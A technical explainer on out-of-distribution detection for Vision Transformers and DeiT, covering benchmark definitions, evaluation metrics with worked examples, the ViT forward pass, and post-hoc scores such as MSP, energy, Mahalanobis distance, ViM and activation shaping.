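# Out-of-distribution detection with Vision Transformers (ViT and DeiT)

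## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how do ViT and DeiT classify an image?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input is unlike a model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign one of their classes to every image, even when the image shows none of them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a large fruit bat. ImageNet-1k, the standard training set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, has no class for flying foxes. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labels the animal "squirrel monkey".

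The network's confidence in "squirrel monkey" was low, so a program that watched the confidence could have discarded the label. But confidence does not always drop. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed the ImageNet-1k classes from the larger ImageNet-22k collection and kept images that a ResNet-50 still placed in a known class with high confidence. A manual check left 2,000 images, which they named ImageNet-O. Its subjects include verdigris (the green crust on old copper) and *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

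An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how closely an input resembles the classifier's training data, so that the system using the classifier can set aside inputs that don't. Since 2021, much of the research has computed this score from the Vision Transformer (ViT), a classifier that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, and from DeiT, the same network trained with a method that needs less data.

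Such a score is useful because deployed classifiers encounter faulty sensors, changed surroundings and objects outside their label set. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) names driving, surveillance and medicine as areas where this matters. Software that receives a classifier's label cannot distinguish a wrong one from a right one by the label alone. With a detector in between, the system can call a person, steer towards a safe state or abstain, which are the responses Bitterwolf and colleagues list. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes new categories as a knowledge gap that somebody has to identify. A detector can flag an image the classifier would have labelled correctly, or miss one it gets wrong, and these mismatches are more common than the name "out-of-distribution detection" suggests.

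### What counts as out-of-distribution

Most benchmarks define out-of-distribution (OOD) images by their labels. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) defines an OOD dataset as one whose labels all fall outside the classifier's known classes. Images of the known classes are in-distribution (ID). In the benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a detector must likewise find images that belong to none of the known classes.

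Bitterwolf and colleagues apply the definition strictly, counting an image as OOD for ImageNet-1k only if no object of a known class appears anywhere in it, including the background. Their own picture of a flying fox is therefore not OOD, because there are oranges behind the bat and ImageNet-1k has a class for oranges. A ViT in the same comparison recognised the oranges with confidence. It is slightly odd that a picture counts as known when its main subject is unknown, but the rule makes sense because an evaluation should not penalise a classifier for correctly reporting a visible orange.

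Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) places on separate axes. *Semantic shift* occurs when an input belongs to a new class, such as a bicycle in front of a driving system that was not trained to recognize bicycles. In *covariate shift*, the classes stay the same but look different, as when the same system drives at night. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs P(X) while the conditional distribution of labels P(Y|X) stays fixed. A survey of medical imaging, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), lists imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group as examples of covariates. All of these can differ between hospitals without altering the disease in the picture.

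Hendrycks and colleagues built a test set for each axis. ImageNet-O contains images of new classes, and ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs of familiar classes. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, classifies only about 2% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, while the graduate students who assembled the set classified roughly 90% correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Under semantic shift, none of the K classes is correct, so the model should make no prediction, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Under covariate shift, a correct answer does exist and the classifier may well find it. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore includes a "full-spectrum" setting, in which the model has to both handle known classes in new appearances and reject new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set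 Recognition* argues instead that a detector should flag night-time images, because accuracy probably falls even though the categories are familiar. The medical survey also says that detectors should find covariate-shifted scans. The same flagged scan from an unfamiliar machine can therefore count as a false alarm under one protocol and a success under another. Most of the work on ViT and DeiT detectors concerns semantic shift.

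Within semantic shift, detection is harder when the new classes resemble the old ones. Fort and colleagues give the example of a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that include mammals, flowers, trees and vehicles. House-number digits from the SVHN dataset are *far-OOD* for this model because they look like nothing in the training set. Photographs from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include trucks, deer and frogs, are *near-OOD*. Koner and colleagues point out that "truck" is a CIFAR-10 class and "pickup truck" is a CIFAR-100 class. A detector for a CIFAR-10 model should therefore reject a pickup truck, even though most people would call it a truck.

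The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is not based on a measured distance. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD as semantically *or* visually closer to the known classes. Images can be close in one way but not the other. For example, an orange and a basketball look alike but have little else in common. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives dogs and wolves as a near-OOD pair, and these are close in both ways. The terms are useful labels for the two halves of a benchmark, but they should not be taken to mean much more than that.

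### A score and a threshold

Almost every detector has the same outer form, which *Vision Also You Need* writes out. A function S assigns each image x a number, and a threshold θ divides the numbers:

$$D_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \theta \end{cases}$$

A high score here means "familiar". Some researchers, including Hendrycks and colleagues, reverse the sign and use an anomaly score, where high means "strange". The best-known choice of S is the classifier's highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). MSP is a *post-hoc* score, meaning it can be computed from a trained classifier without retraining. Other post-hoc scores use the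 raw class scores or the feature vector one layer earlier, which Müller and Hein stress in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024).

A common way to set θ is to take a collection of ID images and lower the threshold until 95% of them pass, so the detector wrongly rejects the other 5%. This requires no OOD examples. For MSP on ImageNet-1k, Bitterwolf and colleagues got a threshold of 38% for both the ResNet-50 and the ViT. The ResNet's "squirrel monkey" prediction scored below 38%, so the detector would have rejected it.

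Three measures of detector quality are common in the literature, and five images are enough to compute them all by hand. In this example, three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six ID-OOD pairs, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC requires no threshold, and it stays the same if the positive class is switched and the sign of the score is flipped. Fort and colleagues put the best earlier results for a CIFAR-100 model at close to 99% against SVHN (far-OOD) but only about 85% against CIFAR-10 (near-OOD).

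**FPR95** is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts, and a false negative is an ID image that it rejects. In the example, accepting at least 95% of three ID images means accepting all three, so θ must drop to 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD image that scores 0.7 and rejects the one that scores 0.3, which gives an FPR95 of 50%. A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95 because a single hard ID image can force the threshold down.

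**AUPR**, the area under the precision-recall curve, requires a stated positive class. Precision is the share of accepted images that really are positive; recall is the share of all positives that the detector accepts. A standard way to compute the area is to walk down the ranking and average the precision at each positive image. With ID as positive (AUPR-in), the order from the highest score is ID, ID, OOD, ID, OOD. The precisions at the three ID images are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average is 92%. With OOD as positive (AUPR-out), the walk starts from the lowest score and runs OOD, ID, OOD, ID, ID. The precisions are 1 and 2/3, for an average of 83%. (That this equals the AUROC is a coincidence.)

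The chance level of AUPR is the share of positives in the test set, which in the five-image example is 60% for AUPR-in and 40% for AUPR-out. Replacing each OOD image with ten copies would lower AUPR-in from 92% to 74% but leave AUROC and FPR95 unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUPR because of this sensitivity to the mix of images, since AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when one class is much rarer than the other. However, AUPR figures from different test sets are not directly comparable. *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026) reports AUPR-out on ImageNet-O with a chance level of 16.7%, because its test set has one OOD image for every five ID images. An AUPR-out of 40% would be at chance in the five-image example but more than twice chance in that paper.

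### One image through ViT-B/16

The scores are computed from quantities inside the classifier, which here is ViT or DeiT. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced ViT by applying the Transformer, a network from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 86 million parameters.

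The model splits a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The number of patches is the image area divided by the patch area, N = HW/P² = 224 × 224 / 16² = 196, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix E maps each patch to a vector of the network's width D. In the Base model D is also 768, by coincidence, and in ViT-Large it is 1,024.

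**Class token and positions.** In front of the 196 patch vectors the model places one more vector, the *class token*, whose starting value it learns in training and uses for every image. The sequence now has 197 vectors, or tokens. To each the model adds a learned position embedding. Without that addition the patches would be an unordered bag: shuffling them would not change the class prediction at all. In symbols, the input to the first layer is

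$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

**Layers.** Each of the 12 layers has two blocks, a multi-head self-attention block (MSA) and a small two-layer network (MLP). Layer normalisation (LN), which brings each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, precedes both. The output of each block is added to its input:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

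**Self-attention.** This is the only place where tokens exchange information. For every token, three learned linear maps produce a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, they give

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Row *i* of QKᵀ contains the inner products of token *i*'s query with all 197 keys, where a larger product means a better match. Dividing by √d keeps the numbers in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row into 197 positive weights that sum to one, and the new vector for token *i* is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these numbers. Each layer of ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel "heads" with d = 64, then joins the results into a vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers and applies one more linear map. From the first layer onward, any patch can use information from any other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues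 measured how far the attention reached and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others attended locally.

The second block, the **MLP**, processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth non-linear function (GELU) and compresses the result back to 768.

**Features, logits, probabilities.** After layer 12 the classifier discards the 196 patch tokens and keeps the class token, once more after layer normalisation. These 768 numbers are the *pre-logit features*, the network's summary of the image. Since the training signal reaches the network only through this one token, attention has to carry whatever is useful from the patches into it. A final linear layer multiplies the features by a 768 by 1,000 matrix and yields 1,000 *logits*, one raw score per class. The softmax function converts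 the logits ℓ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{\ell_j}}$$

The class probabilities sum to one for any image, so no probability remains for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. MSP therefore can't reflect the overall level of the logits, which is one reason to look for scores computed before the softmax.

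The vector a detector gets from ViT depends on the model's training stage and input resolution. During pretraining, the original ViT has an extra hidden layer between the class token and the class scores. For fine-tuning (the shorter second round of training on the target classes), Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced this two-layer head with a single linear layer whose weights start at zero, so the pre-logit features of a fine-tuned ViT are the class token itself. They also often fine-tuned at a higher resolution. At 384 by 384 pixels, the same model has 576 patches, and its position embeddings must be interpolated to fit the larger grid.

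### ViT, DeiT and DeiT III

The forward pass above describes all three models. Their differences lie almost entirely in training.

The original ViT depended on large labelled datasets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained it on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in about 21,000 classes, which some papers call ImageNet-22k) or on Google's in-house JFT-300M, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k or another target dataset. When they trained on ImageNet-1k alone, ViT-B/16 reached only 77.9% accuracy. They attributed the shortfall to the Transformer having to learn locality from examples, whereas a convolutional network has it built in.

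*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT, short for data-efficient image Transformer. DeiT kept the architecture of ViT-B but was trained on ImageNet-1k only, and it reached 83.1% accuracy at the same 384-pixel resolution. Most of the gain came from heavy data augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training images. RandAugment distorts colours and shapes, Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and random erasing blanks out rectangles. DeiT also uses repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of an image into the same training batch.

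The DeiT paper is also known for *distillation*, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network, and this has led to some confusion. Plain DeiT-B, DeiT-S and DeiT-Ti are not distilled. They learn from the labels alone. The distilled models are separate variants, which the paper marks with a small drawing of an alembic, the flask of a distillery. They have one further token, a distillation token, so that the sequence at 224 pixels has 198 tokens where ViT has 197. The class token's output learns to predict the true label y, and the distillation token's output learns to predict the label y_t that the teacher chose for the same image, with equal weight on both:

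$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(p_{\text{class}}, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(p_{\text{distil}}, y_t)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The default teacher is a convolutional network, RegNetY-16GF, with 82.9% accuracy. At 224 pixels, distillation raises DeiT-B's accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%. A Transformer is a worse teacher, and the student reached 81.9% when DeiT-B was the teacher. At test time, the distilled model adds the probabilities from its two outputs. Anyone who builds a feature-based detector on this model has to choose one of the two final vectors or use both. The vectors are similar but not identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 at the last layer. Koner and colleagues attribute the difference between ViT and DeiT as detectors to pretraining data and augmentation. Their explanation does not mention distillation, so it fits the plain,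 undistilled models.

*DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) drops distillation. It replaces RandAugment with "3-Augment", which applies one of three alterations to each image at random: conversion to grey, solarisation (inverting bright colours) or blur. For training on ImageNet-1k, it also replaces cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. In one comparison, this change alone raised ViT-B's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.2%. It also means that MSP applies a softmax to logits that were trained without one. The Base model reaches 83.8% when trained only on ImageNet-1k and 85.7% with pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The version pretrained on ImageNet-21k uses cross-entropy. It also crops images more gently, because aggressive crops often cut out the labelled object.

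| | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-B, distilled | DeiT III-B, 1k | DeiT III-B, 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |
| Teacher | none | none | RegNetY-16GF | none | none |
| Main augmentation | crops and flips | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, erasing | as DeiT-B | 3-Augment, Mixup, CutMix | 3-Augment, CutMix |
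| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | cross-entropy, on label and teacher's label | binary cross-entropy | cross-entropy |
| Weight decay in first training stage | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Weight decay, in the last row, is a steady pull of all the weights towards zero.

DeiT III's only change to the encoder is LayerScale, a learned multiplier for each of the 768 channels at the output of every block. After training, these multipliers can be merged into the preceding weight matrix, so the network still computes the same kind of function as a ViT. Kuang and Wong count LayerScale as a training setting and treat ViT, DeiT and DeiT III as one architecture. They compared four "Small" models that differ only in training method and data, with ImageNet-1k accuracies between 79.8% (DeiT) and 82.7% (DeiT III with ImageNet-21k).

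The name "ViT-B/16" therefore specifies a network's architecture but not its weights. Steiner and colleagues trained many versions of the original ViT with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and released the checkpoints, which practitioners call the Augreg models. Müller and Hein studied OOD detection in 222 of these models, all of which use one of two architectures, ViT-B/16 or ViT-B/32.

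## How is a Transformer's output turned into an out-of-distribution score?

For each image, a trained ViT-B/16 gives a post-hoc detector three sets of numbers: the 768 pre-logit features, the 1,000 logits and the 1,000 probabilities. The detector reduces one or two of these sets to a single number, the score. In the formulas that follow, a higher score always indicates an image more likely to be in-distribution.

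### Scores from the logits

Let ℓ_c be the logit of class c and p_c its probability. The three standard scores are

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c, \qquad S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = \max_c \ell_c, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

All three cost next to nothing, because the classifier has already done the work, and none of them needs the training data.

In a three-class example, one image has logits of (4, 1, 0) and another has (10, 7, 6). The second image's logits are all 6 higher, so both images have the same softmax probabilities.

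| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (10, 7, 6) | 0.94 | 10 | 10.07 |

MSP cannot separate these two images, while MaxLogit and energy rank the second as far more familiar.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed MaxLogit to address a problem with MSP on large label sets. ImageNet-1k contains many classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog. A model may split its probability for an ordinary photograph of a dog among several breeds, which lowers MSP even though the image is familiar. The largest logit does not fall just because a similar class also has a high one. The measured gains fit this explanation. For a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, MaxLogit raised the mean AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are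 easy to tell apart, the mean AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) introduced the energy score. The name comes from physics, where likely states have low energy, so the familiarity score is the energy with its sign flipped. In the paper's example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN almost the same MSP (1.0 and 0.99) but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on SVHN and a texture dataset.

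A short calculation connects the three scores:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = S_{\text{MaxLogit}} - \log S_{\text{MSP}}$$

For the first image above, this is 4 − log 0.94 = 4.07. The identity implies that if two images have the same MaxLogit, the energy score is higher for the one on which the classifier is *less* certain. Logits of (4, 4, 4) give an MSP of only 0.33 but an energy score of 5.10, more than the 4.07 for (4, 1, 0). The higher score is sensible if the three classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, but much less so if they are unrelated, such as a bus, a mushroom and a violin.

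Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the energy score. Cross-entropy training raises the logit of the correct class y at a rate of 1 − p_y and lowers the logit of every other class c at a rate of p_c, which tends to raise the energy score of training images. The loss does not support their conclusion that the score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs.

Those rates of change sum to zero across the classes, so adding 6 to every logit of an image, as in the example above, does not change its loss. Training with cross-entropy therefore does not determine the overall level of the logits, and whether familiar images end up with a higher level depends on the network and its training recipe.

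LogitGap, a more recent score computed from the same logits, is the largest logit minus the average of the others, or of the few next largest. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arguing that softmax loses the magnitudes of the logits. As with MSP, though, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change LogitGap, so it is 3.5 for both (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6). Its advantage is that it can keep growing as the top logit's lead increases, whereas MSP stays just below 1 once that lead reaches about ten.

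### Distances between features

Feature-based scores skip the logits and compare an image's pre-logit features h with those of the training images. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced to the field. The detector first averages the training features of each class to get a class mean μ_c. It then subtracts from every training feature the mean of its class and computes a single covariance matrix Σ from what remains, shared by all classes. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, with a minus sign:

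$$d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c d_c(h)$$

The inverse covariance scales distance by how much the features vary in each direction. For example, if two classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0) and shared covariance diag(4, 0.25), the standard deviation is 2 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the first mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The second mean is no closer to either point, so the scores are −1 and −16. Points like (2, 0) are common in the training data, but (0, 2) is four standard deviations from both means along the second feature.

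Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by showing that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax over a linear layer. The converse is false, since a softmax layer can be applied to features with any distribution. On some models the features fit the assumption poorly because their lengths vary too much, and rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before fitting largely fixes this.

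The original detector also included two steps that most later work on Transformers leaves out. It slightly altered each test image to increase the image's score, and it combined distances from several layers using weights learned from validation images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, these steps reduced the FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%, while MSP had an FPR95 of 67.5%. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since moved to using the pre-logit features alone, so "Mahalanobis" results from 2018 and from recent ViT papers come from different detectors.

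For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k, the Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 means of 768 numbers each and a 768 by 768 matrix, about 1.4 million numbers in total. Scoring an image takes roughly as many multiplications if the detector prepares the matrix in advance. This is negligible compared with the forward pass, which takes about 17 billion (86 million weights applied to 197 tokens). Fitting the detector takes far more computation than scoring an image because it requires a pass over the labelled training set, which the user of a downloaded model may not have.

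**Relative Mahalanobis distance.** Having many features can make OOD images harder to detect. Each principal direction of Σ adds 1, on average, to a training image's squared distance, whatever the variance in that direction. If the 768 features were Gaussian, ID images would have squared distances of about 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. An OOD image that is unusual in only a few directions is hard to detect unless it adds a lot to the squared distance compared with that spread. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, where CIFAR-10 images were farther away than ID images in the 120 directions of largest variance and about equally far in the rest.

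Their fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features regardless of class, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, and to subtract the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{RMD}} = -\min_c \left[ d_c(h) - d_0(h) \right]$$

Up to constants, this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the features fit a particular class than the training data as a whole. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute nearly the same amount to both distances, so these contributions nearly cancel. In the network above, the AUROC rose from 75% to 81%.

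The subtraction can also make an outlier look familiar, as the toy example shows. With equally large classes, the overall mean is (2, 0) and the overall covariance is diag(8, 0.25), because the gap between the class means adds 4 to the horizontal variance. The point (2, 0) now scores −(1 − 0) = −1, and (0, 2) scores −(16 − 16.5) = 0.5. This reverses their order, so the point four standard deviations out now counts as the more familiar of the two. The vertical direction does not help to separate the classes, so its contribution cancels. This is useful if that direction holds only noise, but the score will miss OOD images that are unusual only in that direction.

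Ren and colleagues found that the relative Mahalanobis distance helped ViT-B/16 before fine-tuning but not after. With features from the pretrained model, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, it reached 93.1%, compared with 94.4% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. They conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features separate the classes, so few other features remain for the relative distance to cancel.

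**k-nearest neighbours.** A detector can also do without Gaussians. The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) rescales all feature vectors to length 1 and takes the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image:

$$S_{\text{KNN}} = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = h / \lVert h \rVert_2$$

This method needs no class labels and makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, but the detector has to store the features of the training images. For ImageNet-1k, these are 1.3 million vectors of 768 numbers, which take up about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. An exact search takes around a billion multiplications per image, about 6% as many as the forward pass.

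### ViM: combining features and logits

Feature distances and logits tend to detect different images. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found on CIFAR-10 that Gaussian models of the features did well on far-OOD images and poorly on near-OOD ones, with the energy score showing the opposite pattern. They trained small networks to correct each score and then merged the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, had already proposed a combination that needs no further training. ViM stands for "virtual-logit matching", and it adds a made-up class for "none of these" to the classifier's output. It works as follows:

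1. Move the origin of the feature space. With W and b the weights and biases of the last layer, the new origin is o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The shifted features are x = h − o. The purpose is to absorb the biases, so that each logit becomes an inner product of x with a class vector.
2. Find the *principal subspace*. Stack the shifted training features into a matrix X and take the eigenvectors of XᵀX with the D largest eigenvalues. They span the subspace in which most of the training data lies.
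3. Measure the *residual*, the part of x that sticks out of this subspace. If the columns of R are the remaining eigenvectors, the residual has length ‖Rᵀx‖.
4. Turn that length into a *virtual logit*, ℓ_0 = α‖Rᵀx‖. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones.
5. Append ℓ_0 to the real logits and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the OOD score.

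Suppose that α is 1.5 and an image has logits of (4, 1, 0) and a residual of length 2. The virtual logit is 3, and the virtual class gets a probability of 26%. Another image with the same logits but a residual of 4 has a virtual logit of 6, and the probability is 87%. No score based on logits alone could distinguish these two. Since only the ranking of images matters, Wang and colleagues show that ViM is equivalent to a simple difference, here with the sign turned so that high means familiar:

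$$S_{\text{ViM}} = S_{\text{energy}} - \alpha \lVert R^\top x \rVert_2$$

ViM is the energy score with a penalty for features that lie outside the usual subspace. It adds about as much computation as the last linear layer.

Wang and colleagues motivate the residual partly by the information that the last layer loses. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so some changes to the features change none of the logits. This argument does not apply to ViT-B/16, which has fewer features (768) than logits (1,000). Unless its weight matrix is degenerate, one could recover the features exactly from the logits. The loss occurs a step later, when MaxLogit or energy reduces the 1,000 logits to a single number dominated by the largest few, so the residual can still help, but for a different reason than on a ResNet. Having fewer features than logits also means that step 1 works only approximately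 on ViT-B/16, because a shift in 768 dimensions generally cannot absorb 1,000 biases.

ViM's combined score does not always beat its parts. On SwinV2-B, a Transformer that restricts attention to local windows, Müller and Hein report that ViM had an FPR95 of 1.7% on iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of plants and animals, compared with 13.9% for energy. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, ViM's FPR95 was 75.7%, compared with 47.8% for energy.

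### How the scores compare

Müller and Hein tested these scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers, both convolutional networks and Transformers, and averaged the FPR95 over five OOD datasets. The two models in the last columns are Base-size Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Score | Needed from the training data | Average of 44 models | ViT-B/16 (Augreg) | DeiT III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | nothing | 52.7 | 46.5 | 55.9 |
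| MaxLogit | nothing | 49.0 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| Energy | nothing | 53.0 | 33.7 | 54.7 |
| GEN | nothing | 43.6 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| KNN | features | 48.9 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| Mahalanobis | features and labels | 42.5 | 25.7 | 39.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | features and labels | 41.8 | 30.8 | 37.9 |
| ViM | features | 41.9 | 26.9 | 41.1 |

GEN, the remaining score in the table, is a kind of entropy over the M largest softmax probabilities. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as −Σ p^γ(1 − p)^γ, where γ is an adjustable exponent. GEN uses only the probabilities, so like MSP it gives the same score for the logits (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6). Yet its average is more than nine points better than that of energy, which does no better than MSP. This is some evidence against the view that MSP's main defect is losing the level of the logits.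 On the ViT, however, the results fit that view well, with energy beating MSP by almost 13 points and GEN by about three.

The best score also depends heavily on the model. KNN is the worst of the eight scores on this ViT but close to the best on DeiT III. The three scores with the lowest averages all use the features, and their averages are within one point of each other, so there is little reason to prefer one based on the averages.

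### Why activation shaping fails on ViTs

Another group of methods keeps the energy score but edits the classifier's last stage before computing it. Their designers worked mostly with convolutional networks, in which OOD images often trigger a few abnormally strong activations. (An activation here is one entry a_j of the pre-logit feature vector.)

ReAct caps every activation at a constant, min(a_j, b), with b taken from a high percentile of the activations on training data. DICE leaves the activations alone and deletes weights from the last layer, keeping those that contribute most to the logits on training images. ASH works on each image separately and sets all activations below the image's own p-th percentile to zero. Its variant ASH-P stops there, ASH-B replaces the survivors by their average, and ASH-S multiplies them by e^r, where

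$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p} = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the surviving activations}}$$

SCALE, a successor of ASH, multiplies the whole vector by e^r and prunes nothing.

ReAct and DICE work very well on a ResNet-50. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing*, ran the same comparison on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was:

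| | Energy | With ReAct | With DICE | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 27.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 87.2 | 89.7 |

On the ViT, ReAct made almost no difference, and DICE made the detector much worse. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%. Sun and colleagues note that findings from convolutional networks may not apply to ViTs, but they do not identify a cause.

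ASH does even worse. Its scaling variant, ASH-S, has an average FPR95 of 90.7% over the 44 models Müller and Hein tested, with 94.9% on the Augreg ViT-B/16 and 99.2% on DeiT III-B. But ASH-S improved on plain energy on all four ResNets in the comparison, and on one of them it was the best method tested.

The likely reason is the sign of the activations. A ResNet's features come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ViT's features come out of layer normalisation, which centres them around zero, apart from a learned scale and shift. Guglielmo and Masana show that with non-negative activations, Q is at least as large as Q_p, so r is at least 1 and the scaling always amplifies, whereas negative activations can lower r. Suppose that only the largest of four activations survives. For (4, 1, 1, 0), r is 6/4 = 1.5, and the factor e^r is 4.5. For (4, −1, −1, −2), Q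 is zero and the factor is 1, so the scaling has no effect. For (4, −2, −2, −2), r is −0.5, and the scaling shrinks the vector to 61% of its size.

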